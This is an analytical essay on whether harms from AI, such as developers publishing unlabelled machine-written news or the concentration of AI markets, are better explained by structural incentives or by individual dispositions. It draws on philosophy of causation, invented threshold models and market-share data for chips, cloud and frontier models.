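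Researchers can sometimes check whether different motives lead to the same behaviour. *Social structural explanation* describes Jessica Trounstine's work on segregation in American cities, which found that white residents' racial attitudes vary and that this variation affects politics. But strict land-use rules keep house prices high and poorer people out, so residents who care only about property values and good schools may support the same rules as residents who are hostile to their Black neighbours. Trounstine argues that once such rules are in place, the two groups' choices can become indistinguishable. This does not show that racism was irrelevant to why officials first adopted the rules.

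### Survival without a plan

The other way structure can explain an outcome is through selection. In "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that economists could predict what firms would do even if no firm tried to maximise profit, or knew how to. He imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might praise the drivers' foresight, although they were just lucky. Firms that happen to make money survive in the same way, and others may copy them.

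This effect can be strong. Suppose that a tenth of an AI market belongs to developers that release products after little testing, because they have always done so, and that these developers grow by 50 per cent a year while the careful ones grow by 10 per cent. After ten years the hasty developers have 71 per cent of the market, though no developer has changed its mind.

The example also shows the limits of Alchian's argument. We did not need to know why the hasty developers test so little, but we did need to know that some existed and that they kept their habits for ten years. An explanation by selection can leave out motives but not habits, because selection works by changing how common those habits are. It also takes time, and it works only if the firms that do badly shrink or close. A careful developer whose wealthy owner is happy to cover its losses could last indefinitely. Selection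 would favour careful developers if customers left those whose products failed. Elster's demand that functional explanations come with a mechanism therefore applies here too. Anyone who says that competition selects for haste has to show that haste is profitable and that developers who avoid it fall behind.

### Railways and an emergency brake

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, brought the structural view to AI. At the time, most people divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system does something unintended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. The obvious remedies then target that step too, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culpable users. Earlier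 steps may offer better opportunities to prevent harm.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Train timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a huge war. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe use them only to illustrate how technology can cause harm by changing people's situation.

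AI might do the same. If it helped countries find one another's hidden missiles and submarines, a government with purely defensive aims might escalate a crisis early for fear of losing its weapons. AI would be partly the cause of any resulting war, even if no AI system fought in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a similar account of market concentration. If AI brings increasing returns to scale, so that a company's costs per unit fall as it grows, large companies gain an advantage without anyone misusing anything.

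People's circumstances also affect how they build AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they worried that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

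Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from the assumption that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow off. (Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic processes" express much the same idea.)

The Uber crash is a weaker example of this than the avalanche. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, one decision to leave the brake on would have prevented the crash. They do not show that the risk would have persisted, because they offer no evidence that other engineers under the same pressure would also have switched the brake off, or that competitors did something similar. Some of the pressure also came from one person's reported plans, and a more patient chief executive might have removed that pressure. The case does show that better engineering alone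 might not have helped, because skilled engineers with the same worries could have made the same choice.

### Is there such a thing as a structural risk?

After 2019 some writers began to treat structural risk as a third category beside misuse and accidents. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Jess Whittlestone and a co-author argued that structure is better seen as a perspective one can take on any risk. The Uber crash had structural causes, but it was also an accident, since the engineers showed some incompetence. When people use language models to mass-produce misinformation, there is malice as well as an incentive. On this view it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would be vague.

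One of the two later had doubts even about this, and wrote in a comment under the post that the terminology mostly adds confusing abstraction. Harms come from malice, incompetence or incentives, often from a complicated mixture of all three. We could call a harm structural if it came mostly from incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

This is a good objection to sorting risks into categories. If a harm needs both malice and an incentive, we can't say that 60 per cent of it was due to one and 40 per cent to the other, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length. But we can still explain a change in the amount of harm. Suppose a hundred people would like to flood a website with fake reviews. When this costs 5,000 dollars, five of them do it. When a language model brings the cost down to 50 dollars, sixty do it. Their malice did not change, so the fall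 in cost explains the increase, although without malice nobody would have written fake reviews at either price.

The word "structure" can be vague in another way. Someone who blames capitalism for a harm is blaming a whole collection of rules, habits and institutions, which nobody could change while keeping everything else the same. According to *Social structural explanation*, this makes such claims hard to test for anyone who thinks a cause is something we could alter to change its effect. The philosopher Rachel Sterken argues that Lisa's decision may depend more on her own employer's parental leave policy than on the general roles of wife and mother. Similarly, the claim that competition made the developers careless is much harder to test than the claim that they cut their testing time after a rival announced a release date.

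Part of the dispute is about blame. In the discussion under Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger thought that "structural" often describes reality better, though he could see the rhetorical case against it. He worried that other descriptions lead people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will push them to be less careful. Both could be right, because a firm may be under strong pressure to cut corners and still be at fault for doing so.

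### The disposition in the background

Individualists object more generally that every structural explanation relies on an unstated disposition. Lisa has to want her family to have more money rather than less, and Latsis's farmer has to want to stay in business. Even the grading rule settles the number of As only if the teacher keeps her word.

*Social structural explanation* concedes that structural explanations need people to have some beliefs and desires, but replies that they don't need any particular ones. Lisa may believe that mothers should stay at home, or she may be a feminist who dislikes housework and has looked at the family's finances. If she would quit her job either way, her beliefs about motherhood are not part of the explanation.

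A structuralist can also say that the disposition is the same in all the cases we want to compare. If a market had twelve developers when training was cheap and has four now, and the developers wanted profit at both times, their wish for profit can't explain the drop. Similarly, fires need oxygen, but investigators leave it out of their reports because it is also present where nothing burns.

But investigators do mention oxygen if a leaking cylinder made the fire worse, and the wish for profit, like the supply of oxygen, can vary. In the earlier example, the same training costs left room for six developers instead of four once their owners were willing to lose a billion dollars a year. Satz and Ferejohn require only that a structural explanation be compatible with at least one account of what individuals did, which is too weak to settle such a case. We need some reason to think the outcome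 would be the same for all the dispositions that people in those positions are likely to have. That means knowing roughly how much owners differ and how much their differences would affect the outcome, though not what any actual owner wants.

Similar behavior under pressure is also poor evidence that people are alike. Satz and Ferejohn warned against turning a theory that works for firms with few options into a general account of human psychology. If every AI developer releases its products early while a rival is close behind, we learn very little about which would still do so with a two-year lead.

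## The case that it depends on the harm, and a test for deciding

Both sides have convincing examples, so the answer may depend on the harm. List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, propose a criterion for telling the cases apart. They agree with individualists that political events result from what individuals think and do, but argue that a description of the individuals can sometimes leave out the property that explains the event.

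On List and Spiekermann's account, an explanation has to go above the level of individuals if and only if the system meets three conditions. It must allow descriptions at more than one level, such as a list of everyone's purchases and a figure for market concentration that those purchases determine. The higher-level property must be multiply realizable, meaning that many different lists of purchases could produce the same figure. And the causal relation between higher-level facts must be microrealization-robust, meaning that it holds whichever of those lists is the true one. Almost any large social fact meets the first two conditions, so in practice most cases depend on the third. Jackson and Pettit's cracked flask illustrated the same idea, but List and Spiekermann also specify when it doesn't apply.

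### What makes a difference

The criterion rests on a theory of causation that List had worked out with the philosopher Peter Menzies. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, they argue that S causes E if two conditionals hold across all situations relevantly similar to the actual one: if S, then E; and if not S, then not E.

Suppose a drug comes in doses of 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams, and only doses of 150 or more cure the patient. A patient takes 150 and recovers. "She took at least 150" is neither too vague nor too specific to be the cause. "She took more than 50" is too vague, because 100 would not have cured her, and "she took exactly 150" is too specific, because 200 would also have cured her.

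Facts about individuals can fail in the same way as "exactly 150". List and Menzies show this with research on monkeys by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, which recorded neurons that encode the intention to reach for something. From the firing rates, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same rate. If the neurons of a monkey reaching for fruit had not fired in exactly the sequence they did, they would probably have fired in a slightly different one that encoded the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit. The exact sequence was therefore sufficient for the movement but fails the conditional "if not S, then not E", which the intention satisfies.

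List and Spiekermann's political example is a failed United Nations climate summit. Let S be the fact that governments' interests conflicted too much for any treaty to satisfy them all, and let N be the exact attitudes of everyone in the negotiating rooms. If S was true, the summit would fail, and without S it might well have succeeded. But if N had been slightly different, because a minister had sent her deputy or a delegate had been in a better mood, the governments' interests would have been the same and the summit would still have failed. So N, unlike S, fails the conditional that without it the summit might well have succeeded.

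All this assumes that the conflict of interests was that strong. If one leader could have rescued the treaty with a concession his government would have accepted, a small change in N would have been enough, and we would need to know why he didn't offer it. In 2015 nearly all the world's governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own target. This fits the structural explanation of the earlier failure, but by then the leaders and the price of solar power had also changed.

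### Ten developers

An invented example shows how the same agents can matter a great deal at one level of competition and very little at another. Ten developers run news services and could make money by publishing machine-written articles without a label. Their reluctance to do this, measured in millions of dollars a month, ranges from 0.5 for the most willing developer to 5.0 for the least, in steps of 0.5. A developer adopts the practice if the competitive gain exceeds its reluctance. Once seven have adopted it, readers stop trusting news in general, including news from developers that label everything.

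To apply the replacement test, we exchange the agents for others with different dispositions, keep the structure the same, and check whether the harm would still occur. With a gain of 6, all ten developers adopt, and replacing any of them with another whose reluctance is below 6 changes nothing. Even replacing one with a developer that would never adopt doesn't prevent the harm, because nine adopters remain. With a gain of 1.2, only two adopt, and with a gain of 3.2, six do, which is one too few to cause the harm. If a new chief executive then lowers one developer's reluctance from 3.5 to 3.0, that developer becomes the seventh adopter, and this one appointment is enough to make the public lose its trust in the news.

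| Gain | Adopters | Does the harm occur? | Fewest replacements that would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 | No | 5 |
| 3.2 | 6 | No | 1 |
| 3.7 | 7 | Yes | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | Yes | 4 |

At a gain of 3.7, any one of the seven adopters could have prevented the harm by refusing. This case is the most likely to mislead because the harm would not have occurred at a gain of 1.2, so it is natural to blame competition alone.

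The developers' reluctances are part of the background to the gain, which depends on readers and advertisers. They do not make up the gain in the way that the firing of the monkey's neurons makes up its intention. List and Menzies treat robustness to different realizers as a special case of a more general expectation that a cause will still have its effect when the background varies. They borrow two examples from the philosopher David Lewis. A large bullet fired at a person from point-blank range would kill them in almost any circumstances. Lewis also imagined writing a letter of recommendation that wins someone a job, so that a rival candidate takes a post in another city, marries there and has descendants, who eventually die. Without the letter those descendants would never have lived or died, but we hesitate to say that it caused their deaths, because many small changes would have broken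 the chain. A gain of 6 is like the bullet, and a gain of 3.7 is closer to the letter.

### Replacing one agent and replacing all of them

The developers' dispositions still matter at a gain of 6, because ten developers with a reluctance of 7 would all refuse, and readers would go on trusting the news. The test shows only that no single developer's disposition matters, as with the firms in the layoff model.

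Whether a structural explanation holds therefore depends on which dispositions are realistic. If developers' reluctances never exceed 5.5, a gain of 6 explains the harm whoever the developers are. If some developers have a reluctance of 8, that gain explains the harm only if the ten are unlikely to include four of them.

How unlikely that is depends on whether developers vary independently. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of being the kind that refuses. If they vary independently, at least four of the ten will refuse about 1.3 per cent of the time. Now suppose all ten leave the decision to the same AI model, a case of monoculture. They will then all adopt or all refuse, and will refuse 10 per cent of the time. Each developer is as likely to refuse as before, but the harm is nearly eight times as likely to be averted. Anyone who runs the test should therefore replace agents together if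 they would change together in reality. Researchers can do this in a laboratory when the agents are AI models, but with companies they usually have to rely on comparisons and calculation.

### When facts about the ecosystem are enough

Facts about costs and competition are most likely to be enough to explain a harm when incentives are large relative to the differences between agents. The size of the gain means little by itself. If every developer's reluctance in the example were ten times as high, a gain of 6 would persuade only one developer.

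Strong selection can have the same effect even if no developer changes its mind. Suppose all ten developers would always refuse to adopt, but refusing loses them so much money that one refuser closes every year and a newcomer takes its place. If one newcomer in five is willing to adopt, and adopters stay in business, it will take 35 years on average to reach seven adopters, by which time the technology and the market would be unrecognisable. If four newcomers in five were willing, it would take about nine years. We can therefore ignore the original developers' dispositions only if selection is fast as well as consistent.

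We also need to know less about individual agents when there are many of them. Suppose each agent has a 75 per cent chance of adopting, independently of the others, and the harm occurs if at least 70 per cent adopt. With ten agents, the harm occurs 78 per cent of the time, so it matters which ten we have. With a thousand, it is almost certain, so we still need to know the 75 per cent chance but not which agents are willing.

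Some mechanisms don't work through anyone's choices. If ten services run in one data centre and a flood destroys it, all ten go down, whatever their owners are like.

A coarse description of the outcome also makes a structural explanation easier to defend. At a gain of 6, "at least seven developers adopt" remains true after any three refusals, while "all ten adopt" becomes false after one. List and Menzies discuss the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at red things and nothing else. When it pecks at a crimson target, the target's redness makes the difference, not its exact shade. But if its trainers had taught it to peck only at crimson, the shade would have made the difference. Likewise, competition may explain why readers lost trust in the news but not why they lost it in March or in one newspaper first.

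### When they are not enough

Individual actors' dispositions matter more when there are only a few large actors. If one developer serves 60 per cent of readers, its decision may determine how many people see unlabelled articles, and knowing the average reluctance of all ten developers would help little.

Thresholds can make a small actor just as important. At a gain of 3.2 or 3.7, a single developer decides the outcome, and an analyst whose estimate of the gain could be wrong by 0.5 cannot tell whether the harm will occur. Real thresholds are harder to locate than the seven in the example, so an analyst may not know how close the system is to one.

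Some structures allow more than one stable outcome, or equilibrium. Suppose the gain is no longer fixed but equals 0.6 times the number of competitors that have already adopted the practice, because readers get used to unlabelled articles. If nobody has adopted it, the gain is zero and nobody will. If all ten have, each has nine competitors doing the same, so the gain is 5.4 and even the most reluctant developer carries on. If the seven most willing developers start together, the other three follow, but if only the five most willing start, they give up one after another. The market and the ten reluctances are the same in every case, so even a complete list of dispositions would not explain which outcome we got. We would also need to know how the practice began, or what the developers expected of one another.

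A different problem is that a correct structural explanation of a harm can lead to a wrong forecast when agents adapt. Suppose a government tax on the practice reduces the gain from 6 to 3.2. We would forecast from the developers' original reluctances that only six would continue and the harm would end. But if years of publishing such articles have lowered every developer's reluctance by 0.5, seven continue and the harm persists. Lucas warned economists about forecasts of this kind.

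### Have the individuals already done the work?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's argument about minds and brains threatens all higher-level explanations. Suppose an intention causes someone to raise her arm. The brain state that realizes the intention is also sufficient to cause the movement. According to Kim's exclusion principle, if the brain state is sufficient, the intention cannot also be a cause. An individualist could similarly argue that the ten developers' decisions were enough to destroy readers' trust, so competition was not a cause.

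List and Menzies reply that a sufficient condition need not be a cause. A man who takes a contraceptive pill will not get pregnant, but the pill makes no difference to whether he does. They argue that if causes are difference-makers, whether the exclusion principle holds depends on the system. Where a higher-level causal relation is robust, the higher-level fact is a cause and its exact realizer is not, which is the reverse of what Kim expected. Where the relation is so fragile that a slightly different realizer would remove the effect, both are causes. Sometimes only the realizer is a cause, as with the pigeon that pecks only at crimson.

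Kim uses a stronger notion of causation, on which a cause produces its effect. List and Menzies object that nobody has made this notion clear. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, also thinks that Kim's problem depends on a tendentious idea of causation, but he thinks List and Menzies overemphasize whether a higher-level property is sensitive to how it is realized.

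Even if the reply to Kim succeeds, it shows only that the exact list of ten reluctances did not cause the harm. The claim that at least seven developers were willing to adopt for a gain of 6 passes both conditionals, and it is still a claim about individuals. Watkins described his anonymous individuals with typical dispositions in no more detail than this. The reply therefore helps structuralists against someone who demands a full description of each developer, but a moderate individualist can accept all of it.

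The theory also doesn't imply that no developer caused the harm, even though at a gain of 6 each could truthfully say that it would have happened anyway. List and Menzies explicitly set aside overdetermination, in which an effect has more causes than it needs, as when several members of a firing squad hit the prisoner. The harm here is overdetermined because there are ten adopters and seven would be enough. Their theory also deals only with causes that guarantee their effects. They think extending their definition of a cause to probabilities would be straightforward, but extending their results about exclusion would be harder.

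### Who chooses the replacements?

A sceptic may suspect that the analyst can get any answer she likes by choosing which replacement dispositions to consider. If the gain is 6, a structuralist who considers only reluctances up to 5.5 will find that dispositions don't matter, while an individualist who allows reluctances up to 8 will find that they do.

Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, gives a precise version of this objection. List and Menzies test their conditionals across situations relevantly similar to the actual one, but Jäger argues that nothing determines how many situations to include. Suppose you intend to hail a taxi and wave for one. If we consider only situations very like the actual one, you always wave when you have that intention, so the intention can count as the cause. But if we include situations in which a friend distracts you, you sometimes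 don't wave, so the intention can't count as the cause.

Everyday reasoning does not seem to settle the matter either. In Jäger's example, Anna bets Beth that if she flicked a switch, the light would come on. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth has to pay, even though the cable is brittle and the light might easily have failed.

List and Menzies answer, following the philosopher James Woodward, that the admissible variations depend on context and that each discipline has its own rules. Economists, for example, sometimes require a causal relation to survive changes in what people know and in relative costs. This describes how researchers choose a range but doesn't show that they chose well, and economics has no convention for deciding how scrupulous a realistic chief executive might be.

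A better reply is to report the breaking point instead of a verdict. In the example, with a gain of 6, the harm occurs unless at least four of the ten developers have a reluctance of 6 or more. This is true whatever range anyone prefers. The two sides can then argue about how likely it is that at least four developers would be that reluctant, using evidence about the likely successors to current executives, developers in other countries, or how much firms changed after past changes of leadership. They should also agree on the range before they see which answer it gives. Some disagreement would remain, because the dispositions people have shown so far may be a poor guide to those they could acquire.

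Jäger also objects that too few alternatives can make an irrelevant detail seem important. Suppose scientists draw a disc at random from a box containing one crimson disc and one blue one, and show it to the pigeon. They draw the crimson disc and the pigeon pecks. If the disc had not been crimson, it would have been blue and the pigeon would not have pecked. The exact shade therefore passes both of List and Menzies's conditionals, even though the pigeon would have pecked at any shade of red.

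The same could happen with the choice of an executive. Suppose the gain is 3.7, the developer's reluctance is 2.0, and the only other candidate to run it is an outspoken critic of unlabelled articles. The harm would not have occurred under the critic, so a reluctance of exactly 2.0 seems to have made the difference, even though any reluctance below 3.7 would have had the same result. Jäger's remedy is to remove only the detail and keep the higher-level fact, by asking what the pigeon would do if the disc were red but not crimson. For the replacement test, this means considering a range of possible executives, not just the runner-up.

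Jäger's alternative theory doesn't need an adjustable set of situations. Higher-level facts can still be causes, but a fact and its realizer can never both cause the same effect, so a version of Kim's principle survives. The theory also requires a complete cause to include everything in the situation that the effect needed. The pigeon pecked because the target was red, but also because the target was within reach, there was enough light and the pigeon could move. Similarly, the complete cause of the public's distrust would include the gain of 6 and the presence of enough developers willing to act on it. Jäger separates the question of what the complete cause is from the question of which parts are worth mentioning.

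## Whether costs alone explain market concentration

Of the system-wide harms, market concentration looks the most likely to have a purely structural explanation. Economists often explain why an industry has few firms by its production costs, without referring to particular firms. In AI, such explanations work well for chips but much less well for the models that run on them.

### From fixed costs to few firms

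In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) apply the argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. A developer pays a great deal to train a model before it has any customers, and then fairly little each time someone uses it. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of each unit of use and q the number of units, the average cost of a unit is F/q + c. Suppose training costs 1 billion dollars and each unit costs 1 dollar to supply. A developer that sells a billion units has an average cost of 2 dollars, while one that sells 100 million has an average cost of 11 dollars. The larger developer can make a profit at a price where the smaller one would lose money, even if their models are equally good.

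Price competition makes it even harder to recover F. If two developers have equally good models, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, until the price is close to c and neither earns back what it spent on training. According to Korinek and Vipra, many observers in 2024 thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs. Firms can keep charging such low prices only while someone is willing to fund their losses.

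Newcomers also need chips and electricity. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a working paper on the industry's supply chain, reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from less than two in 2008. A company whose data centres already have power therefore has an advantage that a rival can't quickly buy.

An established developer may benefit from its users' data too, if the data improve the model and the better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra think this feedback matters for language models, as it did for earlier digital platforms, although user data are not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that such learning can favour the firm that is behind if extra data soon stop helping the leader. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a simulation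 to look for the point at which this feedback turns a market with several firms into a monopoly. The simulated firms all maximise profit, so the simulation does not show whether firms with other aims would produce the same result.

Customers who have got used to one model, or built software around it, may not bother to switch. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that more companies now use several models, but that most still do the bulk of their work with one.

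Vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of production, can further protect a leading company. Google designs chips, trains models and builds those models into its search engine and office software. Such a company could deny its rivals an input or give its own products the best position on the screen. Integration could also lower prices, because separate companies would each add a profit margin.

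### Why growth may not make room for more firms

Training costs have risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computation for leading AI systems roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. If training costs stayed the same, a growing market would solve the problem by making room for more developers. The 12-billion-dollar market in the earlier example, which had room for twelve developers, would have room for twenty-four if it doubled.

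The economist John Sutton explained why costs might grow as fast as the market does. *Endogenous sunk costs and the structure of advertising intensive industries* (Sutton 1989) and his later books distinguish costs that firms have to accept from costs they choose, such as advertising and research. An improvement that wins 1 per cent of customers is worth more in a larger market, so firms there will spend more to achieve it.

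An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose firms compete for a market worth S, and each firm's share is proportional to its spending on quality raised to the power r. A firm that spends twice as much as a rival gets twice as many customers if r is 1, and about 2.4 times as many if r is 1.25. When N identical firms each maximise profit, each spends rS(N − 1)/N² and takes in S/N, so it covers its spending only if r(N − 1)/N is at most 1.

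When r is 1, any number of firms can cover their spending. When r is 1.25, at most five can, and this limit does not depend on the market's value, S. The five firms each spend 2 billion dollars in a market worth 10 billion, and 200 billion each in a market worth 1,000 billion. If a sixth firm joined either market and competed in the same way, all six would lose money.

Data from retailing fit this pattern. Ellickson studied supermarkets in 51 local markets and found that four to six firms made most of the sales, however large the market was. Supermarket chains compete by investing in distribution systems that let them stock more kinds of goods. Román (2010), in *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, found much the same in Chile. Supermarket concentration did not vary with market size, but larger markets were less concentrated in retail trades where Sutton's mechanism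 was less likely to operate. Because these are different companies in many different places, the evidence comes close to a natural replacement test.

Sutton's mechanism requires customers who will pay for quality, and buyers of AI models seem willing to. In a later version of their study, Demirer and colleagues report that companies responded to falling prices by moving to more capable models. On the study's scale, the intelligence of the typical model in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

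If Sutton is right, though, it is misleading to say that costs alone explain the concentration. *Endogenous Sunk Costs and Market Structure* stresses that firms choose how much to spend on research. If all the firms in the example spent half as much, the market would have room for ten. They don't, because each could then gain by spending a little more. The explanation therefore combines the technology with customers' taste for quality and firms' desire for profit, so it does require an assumption about dispositions, though a minimal one.

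Senyuta and Zigic's *Managing Spillovers* shows that the lower bound on concentration falls as more of each firm's research benefits its rivals, and eventually disappears. This limit matters for AI because a developer that publishes its model for anyone to use benefits its rivals in this way.

### Measuring each layer

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 3,400. A monopoly has an index of 10,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

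Concentration scores differ widely between the layers of the AI industry. Most of the figures below come from Akimitsu. The cloud shares are for the third quarter of 2026 and come from ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), which reports data from the analysts Synergy Research Group. The figure for consumer applications comes from *The A.I. boom is following a familiar script*, by the consultancy Fideres.

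| Layer | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators (the chips that run AI) | one firm 86% | at least 7,396 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms 57% | 4,174 |
| Consumer applications | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together about 91% | at least 2,760 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | about 1,340 |
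| Frontier models | largest provider 19% | about 1,150 |

The minimum for accelerators is the square of 86, and the minimum for applications assumes that the three leaders have equal shares. The cloud figure is the sum of the squares of the eight company shares that ChannelNews gives.

The figure for frontier models is the least reliable because it comes from a single day of usage in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many different models. Its users probably switch models more readily than most customers. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief from June 2026, describes the model market as "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it, but also says that data on market shares are hard to obtain.

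A more basic limitation is that the index uses only the sizes of the shares. It would be the same whether the firms with 40 and 10 per cent swapped places every month or kept their positions for twenty years. Akimitsu also repeats economists' standard warning that concentration does not by itself measure market power, since a firm can win a large share by being better.

### Where the cost account fits

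The cost explanation fits the chip market best. The OECD lists high fixed costs, economies of scale, long development times and learning by doing, all of which favour companies that are already large. The think tank cep had earlier feared "winner-takes-all" concentration in AI. Its *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment* reports that the chip designer Nvidia became more dominant over the following two years, while foundation models turned out notably more competitive than cep had expected.

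Even in hardware, costs do not explain everything. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal that some chips need, although traces of it occur in aluminium ores in many countries. Akimitsu concludes that this concentration is "built rather than geological", which leaves open whether it results from low costs or government policy. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even doubling its price would barely make the chip more expensive. The danger is that the supplier stops selling, as China did in 2024, when it banned gallium exports to the United States. Costs may help explain why China was able to impose this ban, but they do not explain why it chose to.

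Costs explain concentration less well in cloud computing. Data centres are extremely expensive, and Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows the three leaders' combined share rising from 61 to 63 per cent in two years. A year later it was back at 61 per cent. By then Anthropic and SpaceX, which buy enormous amounts of computing power to train models, had become two of the ten largest sellers of it. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) quotes Synergy's chief analyst describing AI developers as both partners and competitors of the cloud companies. These developers have to pay high fixed costs anyway to train their models, so the costs are less of a barrier to them.

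The market for frontier models has so far become less concentrated, contrary to what the cost account predicts. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, one model, GPT-4, had a clear lead. A year later fourteen companies had surpassed the original GPT-4, including xAI, which had reached the top three within seventeen months of its founding. According to the OECD, the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best quality at some price rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and developers typically hold such a position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

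Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, have added to the pressure. In September 2024, users comparing answers preferred OpenAI's best model to Meta's best open model only about 57 per cent of the time. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than equally intelligent closed models.

A defender of the cost account can reply that the shake-out has yet to come. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms also began with a rush of entrants and years of losses before one or a few companies won. The same could well happen in AI. But if so, the number of developers today depends on how long investors keep funding losses, which depends on what they expect AI to be worth. If investors lost confidence, half the developers might disappear without any change in F or c.

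Consumer applications provide a stronger argument against explaining everything by training costs. A model costs the same to train whether someone uses it in ChatGPT or a company buys it through OpenRouter. Yet the three leading consumer products have about 91 per cent of use, up from 85 per cent a year earlier, while the largest provider on OpenRouter has 19 per cent. Some of the gap may be due to how the two sources measure use. The rest must come from something other than training costs, such as habit, brand or default settings. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) argues that markets for consumer applications are the most likely to tip, especially on phones, where a model may come built into the operating system. Habit, brand and default settings are still structural facts, so the comparison is not evidence against a structural explanation.

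### Publishing a model or keeping it closed

Developers' decisions could matter in a layer of the market where costs allow several outcomes. Publishing a model's weights is a good test of this, because it is a decision that changes costs for everyone else.

Meta began to release its Llama models in 2023, on terms that a company with no belief in openness could also have chosen. Korinek and Vipra argue that Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving a model away did not undercut its main business. Meta was also a latecomer whose first model was clearly behind the best, and they think free release was the only way for the company to matter. Its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept rival social networks from benefiting.

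But other companies in partly similar positions charged subscriptions instead. Google, which also had a large advertising business and was surprised by the rise of language models, charged for its Gemini chatbot. xAI, a newcomer with close ties to a social network, charged for Grok-2. Neither company's position exactly matched Meta's, since Google also sells cloud services and xAI had no advertising income of its own. Meta's position made release cheap, but we can't tell whether most companies in that position would have chosen to release.

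DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, publishes its weights too. It has no social network to protect, so Meta's first reason does not apply, though the second might. Its founder's convictions may explain why DeepSeek does this, but they explain much less about why open models are so common now. Demirer and colleagues found in 2025 that open models had consistently accounted for less than 30 per cent of use. By July 2026, according to Akimitsu, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter.

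Many developers made the same choice, which suggests that something about their position favours it. For instance, foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company may be willing to run its model on their own computers. Alternatively, the others may have copied DeepSeek after seeing how much attention it received, in which case one company's decision had a very large effect. The order and timing of the releases, and what executives said at the time, would help distinguish these explanations.

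The number of capable developers also affects how much any one of them matters, because a single release is enough to give everyone a strong open model. Suppose each developer has a 30 per cent chance of publishing its weights. If there are two and they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 51 per cent. With ten it is 97 per cent, and we hardly need to know anything about any particular developer. But if all ten are subject to a government that might forbid publication, they may all stop at once, and we would then need to study the government's disposition.

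### Partnerships, takeovers and founders

Partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies are so common that they seem to result from the companies' market positions. Computer Weekly's *CMA set to tackle interconnected web of strategic AI partnerships* reported that in 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA warned that such deals could extend the power of companies that were already dominant. That July it joined the American and European authorities in a statement that raised similar concerns. Developers need computing power and money, and the largest technology companies have both. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, so at least three companies in similar positions made similar deals.

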